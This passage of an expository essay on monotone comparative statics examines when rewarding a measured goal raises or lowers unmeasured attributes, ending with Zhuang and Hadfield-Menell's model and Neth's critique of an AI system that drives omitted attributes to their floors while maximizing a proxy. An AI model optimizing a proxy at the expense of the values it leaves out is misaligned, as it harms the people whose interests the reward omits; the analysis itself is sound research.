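The "if" part follows the proof of Topkis's theorem but uses only the signs of differences in F, not their sizes. Let x be a best choice from S at t and x′ a best choice from a higher menu S′ at a higher t′. The meet x ∧ x′ is in S and the join x ∨ x′ is in S′. Since x is a best choice from S, F(x; t) ≥ F(x ∧ x′; t). By quasi-supermodularity, F(x ∨ x′; t) ≥ F(x′; t). By single crossing, F(x ∨ x′; t′) ≥ F(x′; t′), so the join is a best choice at t′. If the meet were not a best choice at t, the first inequality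 would be strict, and so would the last, contradicting the fact that x′ is a best choice at t′.

For the "only if" part, suppose quasi-supermodularity fails because raising m helps when a is low but hurts when a is high. The optimizer picks the high m from a menu that fixes a at the low level and leaves m free, but picks the low m if the menu fixes a at the high level instead. Moving to the higher menu therefore lowers the best choice of m. If single crossing fails, there are two points, one above the other, such that the higher one is better at low pressure and worse at high pressure. If the menu contains only those two points, more pressure lowers the best choice.

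The conditions are therefore necessary for best choices to rise across all menus, including some that may never arise in practice. According to Amir and Rietzke, quasi-supermodularity is necessary if best choices must rise with every rise in the menu, and single crossing is necessary if they must rise with t on every fixed menu. *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity* (Kukushkin, 2009) instead characterizes a ranking as quasi-supermodular exactly when inserting it into a problem with the single crossing property never stops the best choices from rising.

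On one particular menu, best choices may rise without either condition. Take the payoff from the last section whose interaction turns from complementary to substitutive,

F = t·m − 5m² + (3m − m²)·a − a²/2.

If a school can choose any m, raising t from 8 to 20 moves its best m from 1 to 1.85 and its best a from 2 to 2.13, so the unmeasured attribute improves under pressure. With the same payoff function and the same increase in pressure, the result reverses if the school has to buy its test practice from a publisher that sells only two packages, m = 1 and m = 2.5. At t = 8 it buys the smaller one and a is 2, as before. At t = 20 the smaller package yields a payoff of 17 and the larger 19.53, so the school switches to the larger one and a drops to 1.25.

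Seeing a rise once does not establish the condition, but it can rule out that m and a are substitutes everywhere. Suppose the reward is t·m, the best choice at each t is unique, and a fixed menu lets the optimizer pair any available level of m with any available level of a. Then a cannot rise if m and a are substitutes in F throughout. Even evidence from a full set of menus would not establish the condition if it covered only two levels of pressure. Amir and Rietzke show that, with two levels, best choices are higher under the new regime on every rising pair of menus exactly when two things hold. Any increase in one or both goals that raises the payoff under the old regime must also raise it under the new one, and an increase in one goal that raises the payoff under the old regime when the other goal is low must raise it under the new regime when the other is high. Neither payoff has to be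 quasi-supermodular.

### Why the reward fixes a scale for the optimizer

For an optimizer with payoff F = t·m − C(m, a), the ranking conditions are hardly weaker than supermodularity, because F can be quasi-supermodular at every t only if −C is supermodular. Suppose −C is not supermodular, so that raising m from m₁ to m₂ costs 3 when a is low and 5 when a is high. If the reward for the extra m is between 3 and 5, the increase raises F when a is low and lowers it when a is high, so F is not quasi-supermodular at that t. Chambers and Echenique credit results of this type, about adding every possible linear term to an objective, to Milgrom and Shannon, to Topkis, and to Susan Athey, Milgrom and Roberts.

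The reward thus supplies the unit that readers' value lacked. An observer who varied t could measure how much reward it takes to offset extra m, at a low a and at a high one, and compare the two. If pressure stays within a narrow range, say between 1 and 2 in this example, the observer would never see the difference, and it would not affect the optimizer's choice of m.

### What rankings reveal about people's values

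Most people would say that more of each valued attribute is better, other things equal. If that holds strictly, quasi-supermodularity comes for free:

1. Since x is at least as high as x ∧ y, and x ∨ y is at least as high as y, both f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ y) and f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(y) always hold.
2. If f(x) > f(x ∧ y), then x differs from x ∧ y, so x is not below y, and x ∨ y differs from y.
3. Since f is strictly increasing, f(x ∨ y) > f(y).

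So √(m + a) is quasi-supermodular, just as m·a is, even though it is submodular. The theorem's prediction is true in such cases but trivial, because a strictly increasing function on a finite sublattice has a single best choice, the top point, and a higher sublattice has a higher top. The optimizer's F is usually not strictly increasing, because effort and expense make it fall once a is high enough.

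*Supermodularity and preferences* (Chambers and Echenique, 2009) proves the stronger result that, on a finite lattice, a weakly monotonic ranking has a quasi-supermodular representation exactly when it has a supermodular one. In the increasing case, weakly monotonic means that a higher outcome is never worse. Anyone with strictly increasing preferences over finitely many outcomes therefore acts as if they had a supermodular utility function.

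To see why, we can number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on from worst to best, with ties sharing a number, and give each outcome numbered r a utility of 2 to the power r. If neither x nor y is above the other, their join ranks above both, so its number is at least one higher than the larger of theirs. Its utility is then at least double the larger of theirs, and so at least their sum. For the tutor's substitutes table, the new utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16 and the diagonal sums are 18 and 12, so drill and reading become complements without any change in the ranking. *Infinite supermodularity and preferences*, a follow-up to this work, finds that strictly increasing rankings even have representations with a far stronger property, infinite supermodularity.

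If value increases only weakly in each attribute, rescaling cannot always make the attributes complements. In Chambers and Echenique's counterexample, two attributes each have two levels, and the lowest outcome is worth 0 while the other three are worth 1. For example, a reader might want an article to be either accurate or entertaining and gain nothing more from both. Raising accuracy then helps when entertainment is low but makes no difference when it is high, so quasi-supermodularity fails, and no rescaling can restore it. A ranking can therefore show that attributes are substitutes when one makes the other worthless, but not when it only makes the other less valuable.

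Weak monotonicity matters too. Milgrom and Shannon constructed a quasi-supermodular ranking that no rescaling can make supermodular, with one variable at two levels and the other at four:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The rescaled values are v(1), v(2) and so on. The gains from moving from low to high are v(3) − v(1), v(4) − v(2), v(5) − v(2) and v(3) − v(1). Supermodularity requires that these gains never fall from left to right. The first and last are equal, so all four would have to be equal. But v(5) is larger than v(4), so the third gain is larger than the second, and the rescaled values cannot be supermodular.

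Purchase data are no better than direct rankings for testing supermodularity. Chambers and Echenique consider an analyst who records a consumer's choices from various budgets. They assume that the consumer spends up to the limit, that anything smaller than an affordable bundle is also affordable, and that no two choices directly contradict each other. Under these assumptions, if any utility function can explain the recorded choices, a supermodular one can too.

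An analyst who also assumes diminishing returns can sometimes reject complementarity. Chambers and Echenique describe a consumer who buys the bundle (1, 2), meaning 1 unit of one good and 2 of another, at prices of 2 and 1.1, and buys (2, 1) at prices of 2.1 and 1. In the first case (1.5, 1) was cheaper, so the consumer prefers (1, 2) to it. In the second case (1.5, 2) was cheaper, so the consumer prefers (2, 1) to it. The consumer would therefore give up half a unit of the first good for one more of the second when starting from (1.5, 1), but not when starting from (2, 1). With diminishing returns, half a unit of the first good is worth no more to someone who has more of that good. If the goods are complements, an extra unit of the second is worth at least as much to that person. The trade should then be at least as attractive at (2, 1), so the two choices fit a supermodular utility function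 or a concave one, but not one that is both.

### Choice under uncertainty

Choices between gambles reveal more about preferences than rankings of certain outcomes do. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (2, 2), and another gives an even chance of (2, 1) or (1, 2). In both gambles, m and a each have a one-half chance of being high, but only in the first are they high together. If people maximize expected utility, someone whose utility is m·a prefers the first gamble (2.5 to 2), someone whose utility is log(m·a) is indifferent, and someone whose utility is −1/(m·a) prefers the second (−0.5 to −0.625), even though all three rank certain outcomes identically. These choices also reflect attitudes to risk, so a person who takes the second gamble may think the attributes go well together and simply dislike the chance of getting (1, 1).

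The optimizer often has to act before it knows the circumstances, so its choice depends on expected gains. Averaging preserves increasing differences, because if the gain from a higher choice grows with t in every state of the world, the average gain grows too, but it may not preserve single crossing. Suppose a website is deciding whether to expand. Under low pressure, the gain is 4 in a strong advertising market and −3 in a weak one. Under high pressure, the gains are 1 and −2. The sign stays the same in each market, as single crossing allows. If the markets are equally likely, though, the expected gain falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the site expands under low pressure but not under high pressure.

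John Quah and Bruno Strulovici's *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* gives the condition under which such sums keep the single crossing property. Where one market brings a loss and the other a gain, the loss must not grow relative to the gain as t rises. Here the ratio of loss to gain rises from 3/4 to 2, which is why the average changes sign.

The optimizer's beliefs can also change. If the site's gain from expanding rises with the strength of the market, any shift of probability towards stronger markets makes expansion more attractive. If the gain satisfies only single crossing, some of these shifts make expansion less attractive. Suppose the gain is −2 in a weak market, 4 in an ordinary one and 1 in a strong one, where more rivals enter. If weak and ordinary markets are equally likely, the site expects to gain 1 by expanding. If weak and strong markets are equally likely, it expects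 to lose 0.5, even though this forecast is more optimistic.

Susan Athey's *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998 working paper; published version 2002) treats this as a trade-off: weaker assumptions about payoffs require stronger ones about probabilities. Single crossing is enough if the shift in beliefs makes each stronger market more likely relative to each weaker one. The shift from ordinary to strong markets does not meet this condition, because it makes the ordinary market less likely relative to the weak one. Yildiz states another of Athey's theorems, that if payoffs are positive and the logarithms of the payoff and the probability density are both supermodular, the best choice rises with the parameter.

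These results assume known probabilities, which an outsider watching the optimizer seldom has. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, notes that Quah and Strulovici (2012) study when the prediction holds for any distribution over states. Whitmeyer also allows any risk-averse utility function, so the conditions concern only the money payoffs. For example, a change guarantees a move towards the lower of two actions only if it does not raise the higher action's payoff in any state where that action was already worse.

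### Randomized choices

A teacher chooses a method rather than scores and curiosity themselves, and each method gives some chance of each result, so the options are lotteries over (m, a). The usual order on lotteries is first-order stochastic dominance, in which one lottery is at least as high as another if it gives at least as high an average value for every function of (m, a) that never falls as m or a rises. Under this order, lotteries over a lattice need not form a lattice.

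Che, Kim and Kojima (2019, revised March 2026) illustrate this in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* with an example from the 1970s that uses the two gambles above, with levels 0 and 1. The first gamble gives an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the second an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). An even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 0) is below both gambles, and so is an even chance of (0, 0) or (0, 1).

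A meet of the original two lotteries would have to be above both of these lower lotteries, so it must give m = 1 with probability at least ½ and a = 1 with probability at least ½. It must also be below the second original, so it can never give (1, 1). The two events therefore cannot happen together, so one of them must always happen, and (0, 0) has probability zero. But to be below the first original, the meet must give (0, 0) with probability at least ½. The original two therefore have no meet.

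Che and colleagues replace the lattice with what they call a pseudo lattice. Any two points in a lattice have one least upper bound, but in a pseudo lattice they may have several minimal upper bounds, none above another, and several maximal lower bounds. Any closed and bounded set of (m, a) pairs with a highest and a lowest point qualifies. For example, a school might choose among six packages: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) are minimal upper bounds of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

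The Milgrom–Shannon theorem carries over almost unchanged. Quasi-supermodularity must now hold for every pairing of a minimal upper bound with a maximal lower bound. Then, for any old best choice and any new best choice, at least one of their maximal lower bounds was a best choice before, and at least one of their minimal upper bounds is a best choice now.

For lotteries, however, the new condition can fail even when the payoff over certain outcomes is supermodular. In Che and colleagues' example, the payoff is 2 at (0, 0) and (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). Raising a costs the optimizer 2 when m is 0 and only 1 when m is 1, so the goals are complements. The expected payoffs are:

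| Lottery (even chances) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 1) | 0.5 |

If the menu consists of the first two lotteries, the optimizer chooses the second. If a higher menu of the last two replaces it, the optimizer chooses (1, 0) or (0, 1), which is neither above nor below its old choice.

Che and colleagues recover a weaker result for an optimizer that can choose any certain outcome as well as any lottery. An expected payoff is an average, so no lottery beats the best certain outcome. The highest and lowest best choices are therefore certain outcomes, and they rise as usual if the payoff is supermodular, has increasing differences and meets some technical conditions. Other best choices rise only in the sense that each old one has a new one at least as high, and each new one has an old one at least as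 low. This result does not apply to a teacher whose every method has an uncertain outcome, so in that case the condition has to hold for the lotteries themselves.

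## What happens when the two goals draw on the same resources?

Most optimizers work within a budget of money, time or attention. Suppose a website has ten staff hours a day, and each hour produces either one unit of clicks (m) or one unit of accuracy (a), so m + a can be at most 10. As with the tutor's ten hours a week, the feasible set is not a sublattice. The site can reach (8, 2) and (2, 8), but their join, (8, 8), would take 16 hours. The set isn't even one of Che and colleagues' pseudo lattices, because no feasible point is at least as high as both (8, 2) and (2, 8).

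Without the join, Topkis's conclusion can fail even when the payoff meets all his other conditions. Let the site's payoff be

F = t·m + m·a,

where t is the advertising revenue per click and m·a is subscription revenue, which needs both an audience and a reputation for accuracy. The cross-partial is 1, so the goals are complements in F, and t enters only through the reward for m. Since the site will use all ten hours, we can put a = 10 − m into the payoff, which gives (10 + t)·m − m². The best choice is

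m = (10 + t)/2 and a = (10 − t)/2.

Raising t from 0 to 2 moves the site from (5, 5) to (6, 4), and at t = 10 accuracy falls to zero. The join of (5, 5) and (6, 4) is (6, 5). At t = 2 its payoff would be 42, compared with 36 for (6, 4), but it takes eleven hours and the site has only ten.

Stronger complementarity does not reverse the result. If subscriptions bring in c·m·a, the best a is 5 − t/(2c), so with c = 10 the same rise in t lowers a only from 5 to 4.9. If subscriptions instead depend on whichever of m and a is smaller, a can stay at 5 over some range of t, but it never rises. Whatever the payoff, more pressure on m never lowers the best m, and here every hour spent on m is taken from a. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's model of AI systems with incomplete goals also limits resources.

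### Fixed budgets and flexible ones

The situation is different when an optimizer can buy more of what it needs. Dziewulski and Quah (2016), in *Supermodular value functions and supermodular correspondences*, recall the standard result for a firm that buys its inputs at given prices and has no spending limit. If the firm's production function is supermodular, a fall in the price of one input raises or leaves unchanged the firm's demand for every input.

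Many budgets fall between these two cases. Suppose the website can exceed ten hours by paying for overtime, at a cost of k/2 times the square of the extra hours. An extra unit of m raises the marginal value of a by 1, through subscriptions. It also raises the marginal cost of a by k, because both use the same staff. The cross-partial of F is therefore 1 − k, and the best choices are:

| | (m, a) at t = 0 | (m, a) at t = 2 |
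|---|---|---|
| k = 0.75 | (15, 15) | (18, 16) |
| k = 1 | (10, 10) | (12, 10) |
| k = 2 | (6.67, 6.67) | (8, 6) |
| No overtime | (5, 5) | (6, 4) |

Readers and subscriptions are the same in every row. Whether pressure raises or lowers accuracy depends on how quickly overtime becomes expensive, and a strict limit of ten hours is the extreme case.

### What a larger budget does

When the budget grows and the payoff stays the same, Milgrom and Shannon's theorem applies only if the new menu is above the old one in the strong set order. A twelve-hour budget is not above a ten-hour budget in this order, because the join of (2, 8) from the smaller budget and (9, 3) from the larger one is (9, 8), which would take 17 hours.

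The economist John Quah got around this in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (2007) by introducing a weaker way of ordering feasible sets, the flexible set order. To find out whether a rises, we again take a point from the smaller set that has more a than a point from the larger set. The strong set order requires the other two corners of the rectangle, here (2, 3) and (9, 8), to be feasible. Quah lets us move some m from the upper corner to the lower one. If we move 5 units, the corners become (7, 3), which fits in ten hours, and (4, 8), which fits in twelve. The four points now form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle.

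Some move of this kind always works for budgets. The two new points together take the same number of hours as the two old ones, at most 10 + 12, so we can shift m until each new point fits its own budget. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) proves this for any number of goods at any positive prices, provided the optimizer can divide the goods finely. Suppose instead that three goods come only in whole units that cost 1 each. If the old points are (1, 0, 0), from a budget of 1, and (0, 1, 1), from a budget of 2, the only shift that fits both budgets moves half a unit each of the second and third goods, which the buyer cannot do.

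Because the new order is weaker, the payoff has to satisfy more than supermodularity. Suppose the site's payoff is m² + 11a. This is additively separable, and therefore supermodular, but it has increasing returns to m. With ten hours, putting everything into accuracy gives a payoff of 110 and putting everything into clicks gives 100, so the site chooses (0, 10). With twelve hours the payoffs are 132 and 144, so it chooses (12, 0), and the two extra hours have reduced the time spent on accuracy from ten hours to zero.

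Quah rules this out by adding concavity, meaning diminishing returns. For the claim that a rises, it is enough that F is supermodular and that m has diminishing, or at least not increasing, returns when a stays the same. The proof needs only two inequalities, which we can write for the four points above:

F(9, 8) − F(9, 3) ≥ F(7, 8) − F(7, 3), because F is supermodular;

Removing 5 units of m lowers F by no more when the optimizer starts from 9 than when it starts from 7, so F(9, 8) − F(4, 8) ≤ F(7, 8) − F(2, 8).

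Subtracting the second line from the first gives

F(4, 8) − F(9, 3) ≥ F(2, 8) − F(7, 3).

If (2, 8) is a best choice with ten hours, the right-hand side is at least zero, because (7, 3) was also available. So with twelve hours (4, 8) is at least as good as (9, 3), and the site has no reason to cut a from 8 to 3.

The payoff does not have to be concave overall. In the working-paper version of the article, Quah gives the example of the product of two goods, which qualifies because it is linear in each good when the other is held fixed.

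A simpler version for two goods depends only on rankings. The *Supplement* to the article (Quah, 2007) shows that a does not fall as the budget grows if, at any given level of a, an optimizer with more m would give up more m for an extra unit of a. With the payoff t·m + m·a, the site would give up about m/(t + a) units of m for one more unit of a, and this amount rises with m, as the condition requires.

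With a budget of w hours, the site's best choices are m = (w + t)/2 and a = (w − t)/2. At t = 2, raising the budget from ten hours to twelve moves (m, a) from (6, 4) to (7, 5), so each goal gets one more hour. But a site that earns only t·m moves from (10, 0) to (12, 0). This is consistent with Quah's theorem, which guarantees only that a does not fall. A larger budget raises a only if the optimizer's payoff includes a in some way.

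### Cheaper clicks

A feasible set can also grow because one goal needs less of the shared resource. Suppose a tool for writing headlines halves the time that each click takes, so the limit becomes m/2 + a ≤ 10. If the site's payoff is √m + √a, which is both supermodular and concave, its best choice of clicks rises from 5 to 13.33 and its best choice of accuracy falls from 5 to 3.33, even though everything it could do before is still possible.

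Quah's theorem for larger budgets does not apply to a here, because the tool has changed the trade-off between a and m. Gaining a unit of a used to mean giving up 1 unit of m, and now it means giving up 2. The theorem does apply to m, because gaining a unit of m now means giving up less a than before. The flexible set order compares feasible sets one good at a time, so a new feasible set can be higher for clicks without being higher for accuracy.

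Quah, in *Additional Notes on the Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, extends the example to any number of goods that do not interact with one another. If a 1 percent increase in a good lowers its marginal value by less than 1 percent, a fall in its price raises the buyer's total spending on it, which leaves less money for everything else. The theorem for larger budgets, applied to this smaller remaining budget, implies that the buyer purchases no more of any other good. In the headline example, the site devotes 6.67 hours to clicks instead of 5, leaving 3.33 for accuracy.

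### Why more pressure is different

Quah's theorem covers changes in the budget with the payoff held fixed, whereas pressure changes the payoff and leaves the budget fixed. For pressure, Quah proves a slightly more general version of the earlier result that m does not fall as t rises, whatever the feasible set. That result does not determine whether the other goods rise or fall.

Barthel and Sabarwal combine the two kinds of change in one theorem, which identifies the condition that fails for a. For a to rise with pressure on every menu, an optimizer that prefers a point with more a must still prefer it when t is higher, even if that point has less m. The website violates this condition. At t = 0 it prefers (5, 5), with payoff 25, to (6, 4), with payoff 24. At t = 2 the payoffs are 35 and 36, so it prefers (6, 4). Because t·m adds more to the point with more m, a high enough t reverses any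 preference for a point with more a and less m. The corresponding condition for m holds, because raising t never makes a point with more m less attractive relative to one with less.

Barthel and Sabarwal prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Their proof of necessity uses a menu of two points, as does the proof that single crossing is necessary.

Budgets and pressure often rise together, as when a district raises its bonus for test scores and also hires more teachers. In the website's case, a = (w − t)/2, so each extra hour adds half a unit of accuracy and each unit of pressure removes half a unit. If t rises from 0 to 2 and the site gains one hour, a falls from 5 to 4.5. If it gains three hours, a rises to 5.5. Someone who saw this improvement might credit the advertising reward, although the reward by itself lowered accuracy.

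The extra resources may also arrive late. In the overtime example with k = 0.75, the site starts at (15, 15). If its 30 hours are fixed for the year, it first moves to (16, 14) when t rises to 2, then to (18, 16) once it can change its total hours. Accuracy falls by 1, then rises to 1 above its starting level. In the earlier case of the school that could adjust homework only once a year, curiosity rose first and fell later.

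The measured goal is easier to predict. Quah proves a version of the LeChatelier principle, that a firm responds more strongly to a price change when it has time to adjust everything. If the payoff is supermodular and has diminishing returns of the kind described above, and a limit on total hours is the only short-run constraint, m rises at least as far in the long run as in the short run. In the example, m rises from 15 to 16 in the short run and to 18 in the long run.

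### When the attribute helps to produce the measure

So far each hour has gone to one goal or the other, but some unmeasured attributes help to produce the measured one. Return to the tutor with ten hours a week, and suppose that only test scores earn a reward. The tutor spends a hours on reading and the rest on drill. Each hour of drill adds 1 point to the score for a pupil who has done no reading, and each hour of reading raises this by 1, because the pupil understands more of the questions. The attainable score is then

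m = (1 + a)(10 − a).

Suppose people care about the reading for its own sake, and that the value they place on the outcome is U = m·a.

| Hours of reading, a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, m | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Value to people, m·a | 0 | 18 | 48 | 84 | 120 | 150 | 168 | 168 |

The first hour of reading adds 8 points, the second adds 6, and the fifth adds nothing. A tutor who cares only about scores and starts with no reading will therefore increase it to 4.5 hours, where the score peaks at 30.25. People would prefer about 6.5 hours, although the score falls to 26.2 there.

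At 4.5 hours of reading, a little more reading would add as many points by making the remaining drill more productive as it would lose by taking time from drill. In general, an optimizer rewarded only for m will maintain a up to the point where a further unit no longer adds to m, after subtracting what the same resources would have added if spent on m directly. Up to that point, people's goals and the optimizer's agree, because more reading raises both the score and the time spent reading. Beyond it, more reading lowers the score. At about 6.5 hours, where the score falls at a rate of 4 points per extra hour, people who value m·a would also stop. Anyone who values a for itself will want to go at least a little past the point where the optimizer stops, as long as a can still be raised.

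We can now see what pressure does. Suppose reading also costs the tutor 9 per hour, for books, so that

F = t·(1 + a)(10 − a) − 9a.

When t is at least 1, the best a is 4.5 − 4.5/t. A second tutor enjoys reading with pupils and gains 9 per hour from it instead of losing 9, so this tutor's best a is 4.5 + 4.5/t.

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor who pays for books | 0 | 2.25 | 3 | 4 |
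| Tutor who enjoys reading | 9 | 6.75 | 6 | 5 |

Pressure pulls both tutors toward 4.5 hours of reading. Each increase in the first tutor's bonus improves the unmeasured attribute, but never takes it past 4.5. A bonus of 2 improves the second tutor's allocation, because 9 hours of reading leaves almost no time for drill and 6.75 is close to what people want. Raising the bonus further takes reading below what people want. Both tutors have the same technology and reward, so the effect of pressure on a depends on which side of 4.5 hours they start from.

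The stopping point also moves when the technology changes. Suppose each hour of reading adds q points, rather than 1, to the yield of an hour of drill. The score is (1 + q·a)(10 − a), and a tutor who cares only about scores chooses 5 − 1/(2q) hours of reading, or none if q is below 0.1. If new practice questions require less vocabulary and q falls to 0.2, this tutor cuts reading from 4.5 hours to 2.5, while people who value m·a still want about 6.1. If q falls to 0.1, the tutor stops reading with pupils, while those who value m·a still want about 5.8 hours.

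## Is it enough that people value the goals as complements?

It is not enough that people value the goals as complements. This changes how much they gain or lose from what the optimizer does, but it gives the optimizer no reason to act differently. The tutor who drops reading when the practice questions need less vocabulary does so however much parents care about reading.

Take again the payoff in which k measures how much the two activities interfere with each other. Doubling the pressure from t = 1 to t = 2 moved (m, a) from (0.67, 0.67) to (2, 0) when the goals were substitutes in F, and from (2, 2) to (3.33, 2.67) when they were complements in F. Suppose some people value the outcome as U = m + a, so that neither goal affects the worth of the other, and others value it as U = m·a, so that the goals are complements to them. Doubling the pressure changes their value as follows:

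| | U = m + a | U = m·a |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes in F | 1.33 → 2 | 0.44 → 0 |
| Complements in F | 4 → 6 | 4 → 8.89 |

The optimizer's costs, not people's values, determine which row applies. People who see the goals as complements lose everything in the top row and more than double their value in the bottom row. People who add the goals up gain in both rows, even though a falls to zero in one of them.

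It is not enough that people value the goals as complements, because the website chooses according to F, not U. Applied to U, Topkis's theorem predicts only what readers would choose. If readers valued clicks and accuracy as complements and could buy accuracy themselves at a fixed price per unit, they would never want less accuracy after clicks rose.

### What happens to attributes the reward leaves out

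Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system whose reward covers only part of what people value. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and people's utility U rises strictly with each of them. Resources are limited, so the system can reach a state only if R ≤ 0, where R is a continuous function that also rises strictly with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

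The designer cannot write down everything people care about, so the reward is a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system starts from a given state and moves through reachable states, and its proxy score approaches the highest score available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route. Pressure in this model is how long the system has been optimizing.

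Their first theorem is that if the system settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system settles at a state where an omitted attribute a is above its floor. Because the proxy is continuous, this state must have the highest reachable score.
2. Lower a slightly. R falls, because it rises strictly with a, so some resources are now free. The proxy score stays the same, because a is not in it.
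3. Since R is continuous, the system can raise a rewarded attribute m by a small amount without exceeding its resources.
4. The proxy score is now higher than the highest reachable score, which is a contradiction.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives a two-attribute example of the swap. The reachable states are those with 2^m + 2^a ≤ 20 and neither attribute below zero, and the proxy is m alone. At (m, a) = (4, 2), the system is using all its resources, since 16 + 4 = 20. Cutting a to 1 frees 2 units, which raises m to about 4.17. Cutting a to 0 frees 1 more, which raises m to about 4.25. The system stops there because a cannot go below zero.

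The proof doesn't use U, so the end state is (4.25, 0) whether people value m + a, m·a or anything else. Neth points out that only the proxy has to be strictly increasing. The theorem therefore applies even when people don't value the rewarded quantity at all. If people care only about a, and the designer rewards m because the two used to be correlated, the system still reduces a to its minimum.

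### The assumption that rules out protection

The proof assumes that R rises with every attribute. Each unit of a then uses up resources that could have gone to m, so the highest reachable m always falls as a rises. The assumption rules out cases where an unmeasured attribute helps to produce the measured one.

The tutor whose score was (1 + a)(10 − a) is such a case. For this tutor, R is m − (1 + a)(10 − a), which falls as reading increases from 0 to 4.5 hours, so a tutor who cares only about scores chooses 4.5 hours of reading rather than none. If parents value m·a, this outcome is worth 136 to them, compared with 171 for the best reachable outcome.

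If reading did not make drill more productive, the score would be 10 − a. The tutor would then drop reading, and parents would get 0 when they could have had 25. Parents' values and the tutor's reward are the same as before, but reading and drill are no longer complements in producing the score.

An attribute that used no resources could also survive, because cutting it would free no resources. But the reward gives the system no reason to protect it.

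### When the loss becomes large

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that losing the omitted attributes need not make people worse off. To show how it can, they model a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard, so the designers reward revenue and engagement quality.

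For example, suppose revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7. The proxy is the sum of the two rewarded attributes, and the system trades the other two away at equal rates. The last column adds a second group of people, for whom all four attributes are complements. Their value is 4 times the fourth root of the product of the four attributes, which also equals 20 at the best state.

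| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | U, sum | U, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 10.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 | 0 |

Both groups benefit at first, but the proxy keeps rising after both have begun to lose. Over the last 1 percent of the proxy score, the people who add the attributes up lose about 2 units, and the others lose everything they had left.

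The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition, compactness, is that for every level of value u, the set of states that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that people value at u or more is closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either out of reach or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when, for every u, every proxy and every omitted attribute, the system ends at a state worth no more than u if the attribute's floor is low enough.

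One direction of the proof reuses the swap. By compactness, one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From there, if the floor allows it, the system can lower the omitted attribute slightly and raise a rewarded one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u. A system whose score approaches the highest available must therefore eventually end up in states worth less than u.

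In Neth's example with U = m + a, the system ends at a state worth 4.25 when the floor of a is 0, −0.68 when it is −5, and −5.68 when it is −10. The recommender example fits this theorem less well because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Its floors therefore cannot go below zero without breaking the assumption about R, so the loss grows no larger than in the last row of the table.

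Neth also gives an example in which compactness fails. Resources allow m + a ≤ 5, people value 2m + a, and the proxy is m. Each unit of a that the system converts into m makes people better off by 1, so a lower floor on a helps them. With a floor of 0, the system ends at (5, 0), which is people's best state and is worth 10. With a floor of −10, it ends at (15, −10), which is worth 20.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler condition that implies it. They define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal value to people divided by its marginal use of resources. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero, if every attribute's marginal use of resources stays above some positive number, and if U and R are both additively separable. Additive separability makes every cross-partial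 of U and R zero. Relying on the simpler condition therefore means assuming that people do not value the attributes as complements and that no attribute reduces the resources needed to produce another.

Complementary values can produce compactness where additive values do not. Suppose resources limit m + a to at most 10. If people value m + a, every state that uses all the resources is worth 10, so they lose nothing when a system converts a into m, however far it goes. If they value min(m, a) + (m + a)/10, which is supermodular, their best state is (5, 5), worth 6. A system rewarded for m then leaves them in a state worth 1 if a can fall only to 0, and −9 if it can fall to −10.

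### Neth's objections and two other conditions

Neth argues that compactness misses what makes proxies fail, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Valuing the goals as complements is not enough, because it does not guarantee that people end up worse off than they began. The example with 2^m + 2^a ≤ 20 and U = m + a satisfies this condition, yet utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3) and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). People gain in the second case because the floor on a stops the system before the loss outweighs the gain, and because (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources, so the system can raise m a long way before it has to lower a. From any starting state that uses all 20 units and has some of both attributes, the system makes these people worse off.

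Compactness is too strong because no value function with a lower limit can satisfy it. If every state is worth at least some number, then the set of allowed states worth at least that number includes all allowed states, and their attributes can be arbitrarily low. Yet proxies can fail people whose values have a lower limit. Neth replaces m + a with 1/(1 + e^−(m + a)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states the same way. People's best state is still about (3.32, 3.32) and the system still ends at (4.25, 0), but compactness no longer holds because, like supermodularity, it is a cardinal property.

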